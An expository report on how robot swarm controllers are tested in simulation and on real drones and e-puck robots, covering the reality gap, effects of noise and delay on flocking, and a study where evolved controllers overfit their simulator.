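# Testing robot swarms in simulation and in the real world: the gap in results and the lack of agreed measures

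## What a robot swarm is and how it is tested

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, without central control. The group's behaviour results from each robot responding to its neighbours and immediate surroundings. IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, gives roughly this definition in a reference article from about 2014, and adds that a swarm has many redundant robots and relies on no outside infrastructure. Swarms appeal to engineers because they should keep working when some robots break down or others join. IRIDIA lists demining, search and rescue, planetary exploration and surveillance as possible uses. In this report, "swarm" refers only to robots, although the word now also covers groups of software agents, such as the teams of AI programs in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread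 of Reward Hacking* (2026).

Take ten drones that must fly together over a field without colliding. Every drone runs the same program, its controller. Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2013), in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots*, wrote one for this kind of job, and its core fits on a line:

desired velocity = cruising + wall + Σ over neighbours in radio range (repulsion + alignment)

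The cruising term keeps a drone moving at a preferred speed, and the wall term turns it back at the edge of the permitted area. Repulsion pushes a drone away from any neighbour closer than a set distance, for example 10 metres, and pushes harder the closer the neighbour is. Alignment pulls a drone's velocity towards its neighbour's and weakens with the square of the distance between them. With suitable settings, ten drones running this program form a loose pack that crosses the field on a common heading. The pack is an emergent behaviour, a pattern of the whole group that arises from interactions and is not written into any single robot's program.

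Testers also have to choose a task score, a number that measures how well a swarm did its job. For the ten drones, it might be the number of minutes they flew with no two of them closer than three metres. For robots that fetch things, it might be the number of items they delivered in 500 seconds. The goal and the score apply to the whole group, but people have to write instructions for the individual robot, which IRIDIA's article treats as the central difficulty of swarm design.

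Real drones must also cope with noise and delay. Noise is random error in sensing, movement or communication, or random disturbance from the environment. Virágh and colleagues separate "inner" noise, such as the error of a GPS receiver that was within 2.5 metres of the true position only half the time, from "outer" noise, such as fluctuations in how a drone compensates for wind. Delay is the time between an event and a robot's response to it. *FDA Flocking* (2026), a simulation study with ten flying agents, used a delay of 0.4 seconds as typical of multirotor drone swarms. A drone flying at 3.5 metres per second, as Virágh's did, covers 1.4 metres in that time, so each drone responds to its neighbours' earlier positions.

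The reality gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and how it behaves on real robots. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) measured this gap with ten real drones in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*. Their controller's alignment gain sets how strongly each drone turns to match its neighbours. The critical region, where the group wavers between a disordered cluster and an aligned formation, covered gains of 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation and 0.1 to 0.2 outdoors. A gain of 0.15 would therefore have looked safe in simulation but fallen in the middle of the critical region outdoors. The researchers attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of how a drone moves.

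The meaning of "reality gap" varies. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics as a whole, uses the term only for the difference between the simulated and the real environment. It calls the difference in results the "performance gap" and defines it as |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the expected score of the same controller in each environment. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, because a robust controller may score equally well in a crude simulation and in the field. A simulator can therefore be useful without being perfect.

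### Why testing each robot alone is not enough

Testing drones one at a time can show that each holds its height, follows a commanded path and stops where it should. It doesn't test how the program responds to neighbours, so it can't reveal problems caused by delayed messages between drones. Virágh and colleagues simulated ten drones in perfect working order, with no noise and a communication delay of one second. Without the alignment term, the drones began to oscillate on their way to a target. Delay could also make them oscillate as they hovered around it, which the researchers considered a collision risk.

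A swarm's behavior also depends on its size. When Verdoucq and colleagues went from ten simulated drones to twenty, using the same drones and program, the alignment gain at which the group settled into formation roughly doubled. A flock certified with ten drones would therefore need to be tested again before ten more of the same make were added.

Small mismatches between code and hardware can also change what the group does, even when every robot runs its program correctly. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) ran the same behaviours on tabletop robots, small flying robots and human-sized wheeled robots with arms. One cycle of "Fireworks", in which the robots burst outwards and come back, took 7.6 seconds on the large robots, 12.0 on the tabletop ones and 26.9 on the flying ones. The times differed because the program counted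 control steps, about 158 to a cycle, and the large robots ran 21 steps a second while the flying ones ran 5.9.

Timing a single robot would probably have caught that. Another of their results is harder to attribute to any one machine. In "Pursuit", where robots chase each other round a circle, a score for orderly rotation reached 0.98 to 1.00 on the large and the tabletop robots but only about 0.50 on the flying ones. The largest and the smallest robots both kept good order, so body size alone does not explain the difference.

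*Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) notes that nominally identical robots also have individual quirks, and that their sensors miss things or report things that are not there. In its trials, a circling behaviour that appeared in simulation also appeared on real robots, but was stable over a narrower range of settings. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of 53 researchers, practitioners and officials, says that success with one robot does not easily carry over to several, even of the same kind, and that the difference is qualitative. Several robots have to avoid each other and share a radio channel, and somebody has to update and repair them all.

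### What counts as emergence

Researchers disagree about which group patterns count as "emergent". Most accept that emergence involves a property of the whole that comes from interactions among the parts, but they differ on what else it requires. Some call a pattern emergent only if nobody could have predicted it without running the system. Others reply that surprise depends on the observer, and ask instead whether the pattern is conceptually new relative to the parts. A. J. Ryan argued in 2007 that emergence depends only on how finely and how widely one looks. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, hold that it depends partly on what the observer knows about the system's inner workings. Their example is six dots moving evenly round a circle. The dots may be points on a turning wheel, objects carried round by outside forces, robots programmed to make a circle,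 or robots that turn one way when they see another robot and the opposite way when they do not. The recorded paths are identical in every case, yet Vega and Nowzari see no emergence in the wheel and accept only the simple reactive robots as a swarm. Similarly, engineers tend to call 400 drones drawing a bird in a light show a swarm, while biologists and psychologists consider how the picture was produced and disagree. Carlos Gershenson has objected that if emergence is surprise, it measures our ignorance and disappears as we learn. Vega and Nowzari largely agree, and ask researchers to state what knowledge they assume when they judge whether a pattern is emergent. Their strict checklist would exclude much of the work that other researchers call swarm robotics. But their main point, that recorded paths alone cannot show whether a formation is scripted or self-organised, matters for testing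 under any definition. The two kinds of formation may behave very differently when disturbed, so a test without disturbances can miss the difference.

### From simulation to deployment

A new controller usually goes through some or all of four settings: simulation, an indoor arena, an outdoor trial and deployment. With each step, the developer has less control over conditions, and the quality of measurement usually falls.

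In simulation, the developer sets the number of robots, their starting positions, the noise and the delay, and can read every position exactly. The only problems that can occur are those included in the model. Virágh and colleagues modelled inertia, sensor error, sensors that refresh five times a second, limited radio range, delay and random disturbance. They left out GPS outages, and their simulated drones updated in sync, unlike real drones. To compensate, they tested with longer delays than they expected in flight. Verdoucq and colleagues used a simpler model, in which each drone approaches its commanded position with a time constant of 1.119 seconds, fitted to real flights. Their simulation had no wind, communication delay or transmission errors.

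An indoor arena tests robots with real motors, radios and batteries but without the weather. Its great advantage is that cameras around the room track each robot (motion capture), so researchers have an independent record to compare with the position estimated from the robot's own sensors. Imran and colleagues found typical errors of about 8 centimetres for their flying robots and 11 to 15 for the large wheeled ones, with errors above half a metre in up to 6% of readings. For ten drones flying a metre or two apart, those rare large errors would matter more than the typical ones. However, arenas hold few robots, and robot time is scarce. Imran and colleagues used groups of four to six robots and recorded each shared behaviour three times per robot type.

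Outdoor trials add wind, distance and satellite positioning. Virágh and colleagues flew nine quadcopters for 20 minutes inside a virtual square 120 metres across, near Budapest; their paper reports no earlier indoor stage. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes flocks of up to ten, also for up to 20 minutes, in average winds below 3 metres per second. Verdoucq and colleagues flew near Bordeaux in April 2025 in winds about twice as strong, at 18 to 22 kilometres per hour, with gusts of 33. The experimenters still choose the site, the day and the boundaries, and the robots in these flights did not have to avoid buildings or bystanders.

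Measurements are less reliable outdoors. Virágh's team analysed its flights from the drones' own GPS logs, so a receiver error could affect both a drone's flight and the record of it. Outdoor tests are also repeated less often. Verdoucq and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each value of the alignment gain and repeated each outdoor scenario at least twice, on batteries that lasted 15 to 20 minutes. They attribute one outlying outdoor result partly to the small number of flights. Practical constraints can also make a system fit the definition of a swarm less closely. Each drone in Verdoucq's flights had its own controller, but the commands went through the operating company's control centre on the ground.

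In deployment, the conditions depend on the job. Imran and colleagues took their robots on stage, where room size, lighting and the distance to spectators changed between venues, and where the robots shared the 2.4 GHz radio band. The researchers do not equate a theatre with a farm or a disaster site, but it offers much less control than a laboratory. Measurements in deployment come mostly from robot logs and witness reports, and nobody can run the same day again without the swarm to see what difference it made. Even so, Le Goues and colleagues call field testing the gold standard for robotics, because faults turn up in the field after extensive simulation, while faults found in simulation are often unlikely to occur in the field.

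### Why most testing happens in simulation

Even if field results carry the most weight, much of the literature relies on simulation, partly because it saves money and time. Ten real drones need a site, charged batteries and people to fly them, whereas modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time. Verdoucq's 100 simulations for a single gain value, at five minutes each, would take more than eight hours to fly. Each outdoor flight spent about a minute on each value before raising the gain.

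Simulations must be fast when a computer writes the controller, because it tries a large number of candidates in search of the highest task score. Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues describe this method in *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*. A designer specifies a mission, and an optimisation process generates the software for the individual robots through simulations. Many candidates are bad, and *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* lists protecting the robots from poor controllers as one of the two main benefits of simulation, along with speed. When the robots are drones, simulation also protects people below them.

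Simulation is also repeatable. A developer can change one line of the controller and replay the flight with the same starting positions and random gusts, so any difference in the outcome comes from that line. Aljalbout and colleagues consider this impossible with real robots, because real-world conditions are never exactly the same twice.

Finally, the simulator holds the full state of every robot, including its position, its speed, what it sensed and whether it touched anything. That makes scoring easy, but a score that uses exact collision data may be impossible to compute in the field, where no instrument records every contact. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that an optimised controller can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, in which case its high score is not good evidence of how it will perform on real robots.

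A score can work in every setting and still fail to capture what a swarm is doing. Imran and colleagues applied polarisation, a standard measure of how far robots share a heading, to Fireworks and found no more than chance would produce, although the robots were clearly bursting outwards and returning together. A measure of outward and inward motion detected the pattern. After a successful test of the ten drones, or of any swarm, it is still unclear how far the results will hold in the next setting and which measure would show this.

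## How noise and delay change group behaviour in theory

Researchers can study noise and delay on paper, or in simulations simple enough that the cause of each change is easy to trace. Real drones are more complicated, but these models help explain why a swarm can fail suddenly rather than gradually, and why a delay of a few tenths of a second can matter. Most of this work uses an order parameter, a single number that measures how ordered the group's motion is.

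### Two measures of alignment

The usual order parameter for a flock is polarisation:

P = |Σ unit heading vectors| / N

A unit heading vector is an arrow of length one that points the way a robot is moving, and N is the number of robots. If nine drones fly north and one flies south, the southbound arrow cancels one of the northbound ones. The sum has length eight, and dividing it by N = 10 gives P = 0.8.

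Drone researchers often use a pairwise heading correlation instead. Virágh and colleagues calculate the cosine of the angle between two drones' headings and average it over all pairs. The cosine is 1 if the two drones fly the same way and −1 if they fly in opposite directions. Ten drones make 45 pairs. In the example, both drones fly north in 36 pairs, and one flies north and the other south in the remaining nine, so the correlation is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6.

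For a swarm of N drones with polarisation P, the correlation equals (N·P² − 1)/(N − 1), so the two measures carry the same information. But polarisation is easy to misread because its chance level depends on the size of the swarm. Ten drones with random headings have an average correlation of zero but an average polarisation of about 0.28, because ten random headings rarely cancel completely. For a thousand drones, the average polarisation is about 0.03. A polarisation of 0.3 is therefore close to chance for ten drones but evidence of alignment for a thousand.

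*FDA Flocking* uses a third variant, which compares each agent only with neighbours inside its interaction radius of 7.5 metres. Suppose a flock of ten splits into two groups of five that fly in opposite directions. Once the groups are out of range of each other, the local score is a perfect 1, but polarisation is 0 and the correlation over all pairs is −0.11. A report that gives an "alignment" of 1 without the formula could therefore be describing a flock that has split.

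A high correlation between robots' headings doesn't prove that they are coordinating. When Virágh and colleagues gave their simulated drones a very short radio range, each drone headed for the shared target on its own. Their headings were well correlated, but the drones could collide because they had little information about each other.

### Order, disorder and the region between

Much of the theory builds on a model that Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. Each particle moves at a constant speed. At every time step, it takes the average heading of the particles within a fixed radius and adds a random error. With little noise, the particles end up moving in roughly the same direction and polarisation is close to 1. With a lot of noise, they wander independently and polarisation is close to 0. Physicists call this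 change a phase transition, by analogy with freezing, and the noise that drives it the control parameter. *The Physics of the Vicsek Model* (2015) notes that density can also be the control parameter. In the drone experiments of Verdoucq and colleagues, the control parameter was the alignment gain.

Polarisation fluctuates most near the transition between order and disorder. In a well-ordered flock, a robot that strays soon turns back towards its neighbours' heading, so the group hardly changes. In a disordered group, the robots' random turns mostly cancel out. Near the transition, alignment is strong enough for a chance agreement among a few robots to spread, but too weak to make it last, so large parts of the group repeatedly line up and then lose their alignment.

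The same mechanism makes the group sensitive to outside disturbance. According to a result that Verdoucq and colleagues borrow from physics, the group's response to a small push is proportional to the fluctuations it shows when nobody pushes it. Physicists call this responsiveness susceptibility. It may help a flock dodge an intruder, but Verdoucq and colleagues warn that it also leaves the swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings.

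*Mutual Information as a Tool for Identifying Phase Transitions* explains that the susceptibility would be infinite at one exact noise level in an infinitely large group, but has a sharp, finite peak in a finite group. Small swarms therefore have a critical region instead of a critical point. In Verdoucq's simulations, this region was clearer with twenty drones than with ten.

Horton and Holubec (2025), in *Order-Disorder Transition and Phase Separation in Delay Vicsek Model*, measured the noise level at which order gives way to disorder, using up to 131,072 simulated agents. Noise ranged from 0 (no error) to 1 (a completely random heading). In the denser of their two set-ups, with no delay, the transition occurred at 0.478. Just below that level, dense bands of aligned agents travelled through a disordered background, and above it the whole group was disordered.

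Suppose a developer's simulation assumes a noise level of 0.46, but the true level is 0.50. The simulation will show moving bands, while the real group will have no common direction. Far from this boundary, the same error would hardly matter. By a rough estimate, going from 0.10 to 0.14 lowers polarisation by only about 0.02. A small modelling error near a transition can therefore change the kind of behaviour, while elsewhere it only makes the behaviour slightly better or worse. The outdoor shift in Verdoucq's critical region is an error of the kind that can change a group's behaviour from one type to another.

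Leaving out delay can have the same effect. When Horton and Holubec made their agents respond to neighbours as they had been one time step earlier, the boundary between bands and disorder unexpectedly rose from a noise level of 0.478 to 0.613. With five steps of delay, it rose to 0.677. At a noise level of 0.55, a simulation without delay therefore predicts disorder, while one with delay predicts bands. Short delays made the fully ordered state more resistant to noise, but long ones made it less so.

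Holubec and Cichos (2026), in *Feedback control and delayed interactions in active matter*, find a similar pattern across flocking models, in which short delays tend to promote order and long ones disorder. Their explanation is that a short delay lets agents average out brief fluctuations, while a long one stops them from keeping up with what the group is doing.

These simulations also show how a tester could miss a transition. A sharp peak in the fluctuations would normally mark it, but this peak disappeared as the delay grew. Averages can also mislead, because a single run at the boundary kept switching between a more ordered and a less ordered state. A mean polarisation of 0.5 could describe a steady half-ordered group, or one that spends half its time at 0.9 and half at 0.1. Horton and Holubec ran their simulations for a million time steps and still had too few long records to determine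 how delay affects the rate of switching. A drone flight that holds each setting for a minute may record only one of the two states.

The figure of 0.478 is not a reliable guide to how drones behave, because the agents in this model are massless points that cannot collide. The bands also appear only in large groups, and in small groups the change looks gradual.

### How delay produces oscillation

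In the models above, some delay can help a group hold a common heading. Keeping a distance is different, and a toy equation shows why. Let e be a robot's spacing error, the number of metres by which it is too far from its neighbour. The robot corrects the error at a speed proportional to its size, but it reacts to the error as it was T seconds ago:

e′(t) = −K · e(t − T)

Here e′ is the rate at which the error changes. K is the gain: with K = 1.2 per second, a robot that sees an error of one metre closes the gap at 1.2 metres per second. What happens depends only on the product KT. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the cases:

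- If KT is at most 1/e (about 0.37, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718), the error shrinks without oscillating.
- If KT is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the robot overshoots, but the swings die out.
- If KT is above π/2, the swings grow.

At exactly π/2 they continue at the same size.

Both limits come from trying a solution of the form e(t) = A·exp(λt), where A is the starting size and λ is the rate of growth or decay. Substituting it into the equation gives λ = −K·exp(−λT). For a smooth decay, λ must be a negative real number. Writing x for −λT turns the condition into KT = x·exp(−x). The right-hand side is never larger than 1/e, so smooth decay is impossible when KT is above 1/e.

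The upper limit is the value of KT at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) works through this calculation for the same equation, applied to roots instead of robots. The result is KT = π/2, with each full swing lasting 4T, so the delay is a quarter of a cycle. By the time the robot acts on its largest error, it is already back at the right distance, so it overshoots.

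With K = 1.2 per second, the first limit is a delay of 0.31 seconds and the second is a delay of 1.31 seconds. The table shows what happens when a robot that has been two metres too far away begins to correct its distance.

| Delay T | KT | What happens to the two-metre error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.12 | It shrinks smoothly, halving about every half second |
| 0.4 s | 0.48 | The robot overshoots by about 6 centimetres and then settles |
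| 1.5 s | 1.80 | The robot ends up 2.6 metres too close, and each later swing is about a fifth larger |

In the last case, the swings would exceed ten metres within half a minute if nothing blocked the robot. All three rows use the same robot and controller.

The equation is only an illustration and leaves out, among other things, a drone's inertia. Virágh's quadcopters took roughly a second to approach a commanded velocity. With a lag of that size added to the equation, swings start to grow at a delay of 0.94 seconds instead of 1.31. A developer who ignored the lag would therefore wrongly consider a one-second delay safe. Lowering K raises the limit but makes the robot correct its errors more slowly.

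A group has a similar limit. Suppose that each robot adjusts some value, such as its speed, towards those of its neighbours. Olfati-Saber and Murray proved that the robots will agree only if the delay is below π/(2λₙ), a result that *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) restates. Here λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records which robots respond to which. With a gain of 1 per second on each link, ten robots in a chain can tolerate a delay of 0.40 seconds. If all ten respond to each other, the limit falls to 0.16 seconds, because each robot adds up nine corrections and overreacts. *Distributed Decision Through Self-Synchronizing Sensor Networks in the Presence of Propagation Delays* (2007) points out that networks with a few highly connected members are fragile for this reason.

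A longer radio range can therefore make a swarm less tolerant of delay. A very short range does not solve this, because Virágh's simulated drones could form a stable flock only when their range was well above the distance at which they repelled each other. A controller that averages its neighbours' corrections instead of adding them avoids most of the problem. The limit assumes that a robot compares its neighbours' old values with an equally old value of its own, whereas Virágh's drones used old data about their neighbours and fresh data about themselves.

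The effect of a delay can depend on its type as well as its length. Holubec and Cichos describe models of locusts marching round a circular arena, in which the group occasionally reverses direction. A longer response delay, the time an animal takes to act, always made reversals rarer. A longer transmission delay, the time a signal takes to arrive, could make them rarer or more frequent, depending on the response delay. Studies of collective motion often do not distinguish between the two types of delay.

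The delay in radio links also varies. Müller-Bender and Valani (2026), in *Intermittent flocking and fractal collective order induced by time-varying delays*, simulated 1,000 particles with a mean delay of one time unit. When the delay was constant, the group fluctuated rapidly between strong and weak order. When the delay rose and fell regularly by 14% around the same mean, the group kept almost perfect order for long periods, with brief breakdowns. A short test could easily fall inside one of the long periods and miss the breakdowns. However, the effect requires particles whose headings change chaotically even when they are alone, and engineers do not build drones that way. The study shows that the average delay is not always enough to predict how a group will behave, but it gives no reason to expect this pattern in a real swarm.

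### Adding friction

The alignment term in Virágh's controller damps oscillations caused by delay, because it works like friction between neighbouring drones. For drone i and its neighbour j, it is:

C · (v_j − v_i) / max(r_min, d)²

Here v_i and v_j are the two velocities, d is the distance between the drones and C sets the strength of the term. The minimum distance r_min, one metre in the flocking simulations, stops the term from growing very large when two drones are very close. With C = 20 square metres, the value used in one of the real flights, a neighbour contributes a fifth of the velocity difference at ten metres and four fifths at five metres.

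The repulsion rule responds to distance, so a late measurement makes a drone keep moving away from its neighbour after the gap has opened. Friction responds to relative speed, so it slows two drones that are moving quickly towards or away from each other, much as a shock absorber stops a car from bouncing on its springs.

The team tested how much friction was needed by simulating groups of ten and twenty drones with delays of up to two seconds and a range of noise levels. They limited acceleration to 6 metres per second squared and averaged each result over ten runs. The drones did not form a well-aligned flock when friction was weak, but they did when it was strong, even with noise and long delays.

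A stationary drone has no heading, so the team assessed hovering by average speed instead, which should be zero once the drones have settled. In these runs, stronger friction or weaker repulsion reduced the oscillations caused by delay. Adding noise also reduced them in some cases, because random disturbances stop the drones from oscillating in sync. A developer who tests delay first and noise afterwards may therefore misjudge their combined effect.

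Strong friction slows the flock down, and at an extreme setting, drones that start at rest barely move.

In the team's outdoor flights, small oscillations appeared near the virtual walls but quickly died away, and after the flock hit a wall, its heading correlation returned to about 1. In a second test, the drones flew to a target point, hovered above it in a steady grid and then followed it as a car carried it across the field. The flights are good evidence that the controller could cope with the wind and delay at that site, but weaker evidence that the friction term was the reason, because the team reports no flight without it. The team also says that communication delay is hard to measure, and does not report how long it was in these flights.

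Matching velocities between neighbours, which acts like friction, may not always be enough to keep a group aligned under delay and noise. The basic controller in Jond and Saska's *FDA Flocking* matches velocities, but its ten simulated agents did not consistently reach full alignment with a delay of 0.4 seconds and position errors of about half a metre. Jond and Saska then had each agent estimate its neighbours' future velocities from their current acceleration and steer partly by that estimate. Alignment stayed close to its level without delay or noise. Estimating too far ahead can itself make the group unstable, and Jond and Saska have yet to try the method on real drones.

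### When the starting state decides the result

All the models so far contain an explicit rule for matching headings or velocities. *Spatial flocking* (Farkas and Wang, 2017) has no such rule. Its 200 simulated agents moved through a cube 50 metres wide, and any agent that left through one face re-entered through the opposite one. Each agent tried to keep a speed of 5 metres per second and moved away from others within 10 metres. These two rules were enough to produce a flock, because two agents that met at a wide angle usually parted at a narrower one.

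In 500 noise-free runs from random headings, every group became ordered, and did so fairly quickly once the change had started. But the change came anywhere between 10,000 and 1,000,000 seconds of simulated time (roughly three hours to twelve days), so anyone who watched for only 20 minutes would have concluded that these agents do not flock.

Farkas and Wang then added noise as a random push, independent for each agent and each moment. At a strength of 50 in the model's units, groups that started with random headings never became ordered, while groups that started in order stayed ordered. The state of the group therefore depends on its history as well as on present conditions, which physicists call hysteresis.

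The starting position can therefore decide the result of a test. Operators often find it convenient to launch drones in a grid, all facing the same way. A flock that keeps formation from such a start may be unable to form up again after an obstacle or a gust has scattered it. If a swarm has hysteresis, tests from an ordered start and a scattered start can give opposite results in the same wind without either being wrong.

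A delay of one or two milliseconds, in which an agent moves at most a centimetre, changed how quickly order emerged. In groups whose agents started with the same heading, delays of up to 50 milliseconds reduced order roughly in proportion to their length but did not destroy it. Farkas and Wang conclude that order is more sensitive to delay than to uncorrelated noise. One plausible reason is that independent errors partly cancel when an agent has many neighbours, while delayed positions are all out of date in the same way.

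The ranking of noise and delay depends on the ranges tested, because there is no natural conversion between milliseconds of delay and units of noise. The result also fits poorly with Holubec and Cichos's finding that short delays tend to promote order. At least two differences between the models could explain this. Farkas and Wang's agents have no alignment rule that could benefit from averaging, and they respond late even to changes in their own speed. The thresholds in milliseconds are also specific to Farkas and Wang's model. Drones using other controllers fly in formation with delays of several tenths of a second.

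### Which noise a real site contains

Every model in this section requires a choice of how noise enters as well as how much to add. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models* shows that the nature of the transition between order and disorder depends crucially on how the noise enters. According to the review *Collective motion* (2010), order is lost gradually when the random error is in the heading an agent finally takes, but suddenly when the error is in what the agent perceives of its neighbours. Group size also matters, since Horton and Holubec applied noise to the heading and still found a sudden change in their very large groups.

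A drone is subject to both kinds of noise. A gust that turns it after it has chosen a heading resembles the first kind, and a wrong position report from a neighbour resembles the second. Two sites with equally large errors could therefore fail in different ways, one slowly enough for an operator to notice and the other too quickly.

Models also tend to treat each robot's errors as independent, but real errors can be correlated. If a satellite positioning error shifts every drone's reading two metres east, the calculated distances between the drones remain correct. If each reading is off by two metres in a different direction, two drones could be four metres closer than they appear. Similarly, a broad gust may carry the whole flock sideways without changing its spacing, while a small eddy may push one drone into another.

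*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) derives simple formulas for the success of simulated drone swarms. It describes these as mathematical properties of the models and treats validation on hardware as a separate question. Virágh and colleagues fitted the positioning noise in their simulation to data from a GPS receiver, but the receiver was lying on the ground, where, they note, position errors are usually larger and change faster than in flight. They tried a range of values for outside disturbances such as wind. Such a range can show how much independent buffeting the simulated flock would withstand, but only measurements over a particular field can show whether gusts there strike one drone at a time or all ten together.

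## Indoor experiments with the same controller in simulation and on robots

Controllers that do well in simulation can score poorly on robots even in an indoor arena. This should be one of the easiest places to repeat a simulated score, because it has no wind or GPS error and the developer knows its exact shape in advance. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared ten methods by which a computer writes the controller, using twenty small wheeled robots at IRIDIA. Nine of the ten produced controllers that did well in simulation but, on the robots, scored only slightly better than a program that wanders at random.

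### Ten design methods and five missions

The robots were e-pucks, which are 7 centimetres across and drive on two wheels. They can sense nearby obstacles, light, the shade of the floor, and the number and rough direction of their neighbours. They worked in a walled, twelve-sided arena about 2.5 metres across, with a floor area of 4.91 square metres.

Nine of the methods were versions of neuro-evolution. Every robot runs a copy of the same neural network, which takes 25 inputs, nearly all of them sensor readings, and outputs the speeds of the two wheels. The network's weights are numbers that set how strongly each input affects each output, and an evolutionary algorithm finds them by trial and error in simulation. The simplest of the nine methods, EvoStick, starts with 100 random networks, keeps the 20 that score best, makes 80 altered copies of them and repeats. The others use more advanced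 search algorithms, and some also evolve the wiring of the network.

The tenth method, Chocolate, builds a controller from six ready-made behaviours (explore, stop, move towards or away from light, and move towards or away from neighbours) and six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. A search algorithm picks the parts, connects them and tunes their settings, but it cannot create new ones. For a mission that rewards robots for gathering on a black patch, it might produce "explore until the floor is black, then stop". Chocolate's designers accepted this restriction because they hoped it would make the controllers less sensitive to the reality gap.

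As a control, the team added a random walk, in which the robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns on the spot for a random time and drives on. Nobody had tuned this program for any mission.

| Mission | Task | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR-aggregation | Gather on one of two black patches | Time robots spend on the patch that holds the majority, added up over all robots | 180 s |
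| Homing | Cross the arena to a black patch | Robots on the patch at the end | 120 s |
| Foraging | Find a black "food" patch and return to a white nest | Round trips | 180 s |
| Shelter | Gather in a white area with walls on three sides | Time spent in the shelter, added up over all robots | 180 s |
| Directional gate | Drive through a gate from north to south | Crossings in the right direction minus crossings in the wrong one | 120 s |

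Evolutionary search involves chance, so two searches for the same mission produce different controllers. The team therefore ran each method ten times on each mission, which gave 500 controllers. Each search had a budget of 200,000 simulated runs, for a total of 100 million runs, or nearly 500 years of simulated swarm time. Running all 500 controllers once on the robots takes about 22 hours.

All the methods used the same simulator, whose developers based its e-puck models on data from real sensors and motors. All of them also added noise to the simulated sensors and motors and varied the starting positions, which is the standard advice for narrowing the reality gap. The team put the finished controllers on the robots without changes, ran the robot trials in random order, and discarded no trials.

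### What happened on the robots

In simulation, every design method scored higher than the random walk, and the differences were statistically significant. The neural networks scored about as well as Chocolate, and in some cases better. On the robots, the networks' scores fell to only marginally above those of the random walk. Chocolate's scores also fell, but by less, and it did significantly better than all nine network methods. The random walk scored about the same in both settings.

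To combine scores from different missions, Hasselmann and colleagues rescaled them so that, in each mission, the worst result any design method had on the robots became 0 and the best became 1. For example, if the foraging scores on the robots ran from 2 to 14 round trips, a simulated score of 18 would become (18 − 2)/(14 − 2), or 1.33. Many of the simulated scores were above 1, meaning they were higher than any score achieved on the robots in the same mission.

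The few differences between the nine network methods in simulation also disappeared on the robots. The advanced search algorithms gave no relevant improvement over EvoStick in either setting. Simulated scores could therefore make a new search algorithm look better even if it does not improve real swarms. A developer who used these scores to choose between a network and Chocolate would sometimes have picked the network and, going by the overall results, ended up with a worse swarm.

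### What the random walk shows about the simulator

The random walk is evidence that a bad simulator did not cause such a large drop. It ran in the same simulator as the networks, but its score hardly changed on the robots, and the robots' paths looked almost the same as in simulation. The simulator must therefore have been roughly right about how an e-puck drives and detects a wall.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. In these experiments, the reality gap was the same for every controller because the simulator, robots and arena were the same. The performance gap was large for the networks, smaller for Chocolate and close to zero for the random walk.

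The random walk is an easy test, though. It uses the wheels and obstacle sensors but ignores light, the floor and the direction of neighbours, so it doesn't test how well the simulator models those. The robots also turn away from whatever they meet, which tends to keep them spread out. And a program that scores poorly in simulation has little room to score worse on real robots. In the directional gate mission, for example, robots that wander at random should pass through in both directions about equally often, which gives a score near zero both in simulation and on real robots.

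Chocolate partly addresses this weakness. Its controllers can respond to light, the floor and neighbours, which they sense through the same software interface as the networks, and they still performed the missions reasonably well on the robots. This also shows that twenty e-pucks could do these missions, and that a search of 200,000 simulated runs was enough to find a working controller.

### Overfitting to the simulator

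Hasselmann and colleagues read the result as a kind of overfitting. A machine-learning model overfits when it picks up accidental features of its training data and then does worse on new data. Here the simulator corresponds to the training data. Every simulator has quirks, and a search that selects networks only by score will keep any network that scores well because of them.

For example, a simulated e-puck that touches a wall slips along it. A network could come to rely on this by steering the robot into the wall at an angle, so that the wall guides it round the arena. A real e-puck with the same network would be more likely to get stuck. The team does not report this behaviour, but its real robots did end up in clusters, mostly against the walls.

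Adding noise to the simulation did not prevent the problem. One likely reason is that random errors make simulated readings less certain without changing the simulation's underlying rules. A network trained with noisy distance sensors learns to cope with imprecise distance readings, but not with sticky walls if every simulated wall is slippery.

The results for the three kinds of controller fit the overfitting explanation well. The random walk involved no search and lost almost no performance on the robots, Chocolate searched a small set of possible controllers and lost a little, and the networks came from a much larger set and lost a lot. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should find ways to restrict neuro-evolution too, for instance by stopping the search before it adapts to the details of the simulator. Developers can also check for overfitting by testing the controller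 in a pseudo-reality, a second simulation that is deliberately different from the first.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the set's size. Chocolate also differs from the networks in its search algorithm, and people who knew the e-puck wrote Chocolate's behaviours by hand. Those behaviours suit missions built around lights, floor patches and gathering, so part of Chocolate's advantage may come from this human knowledge.

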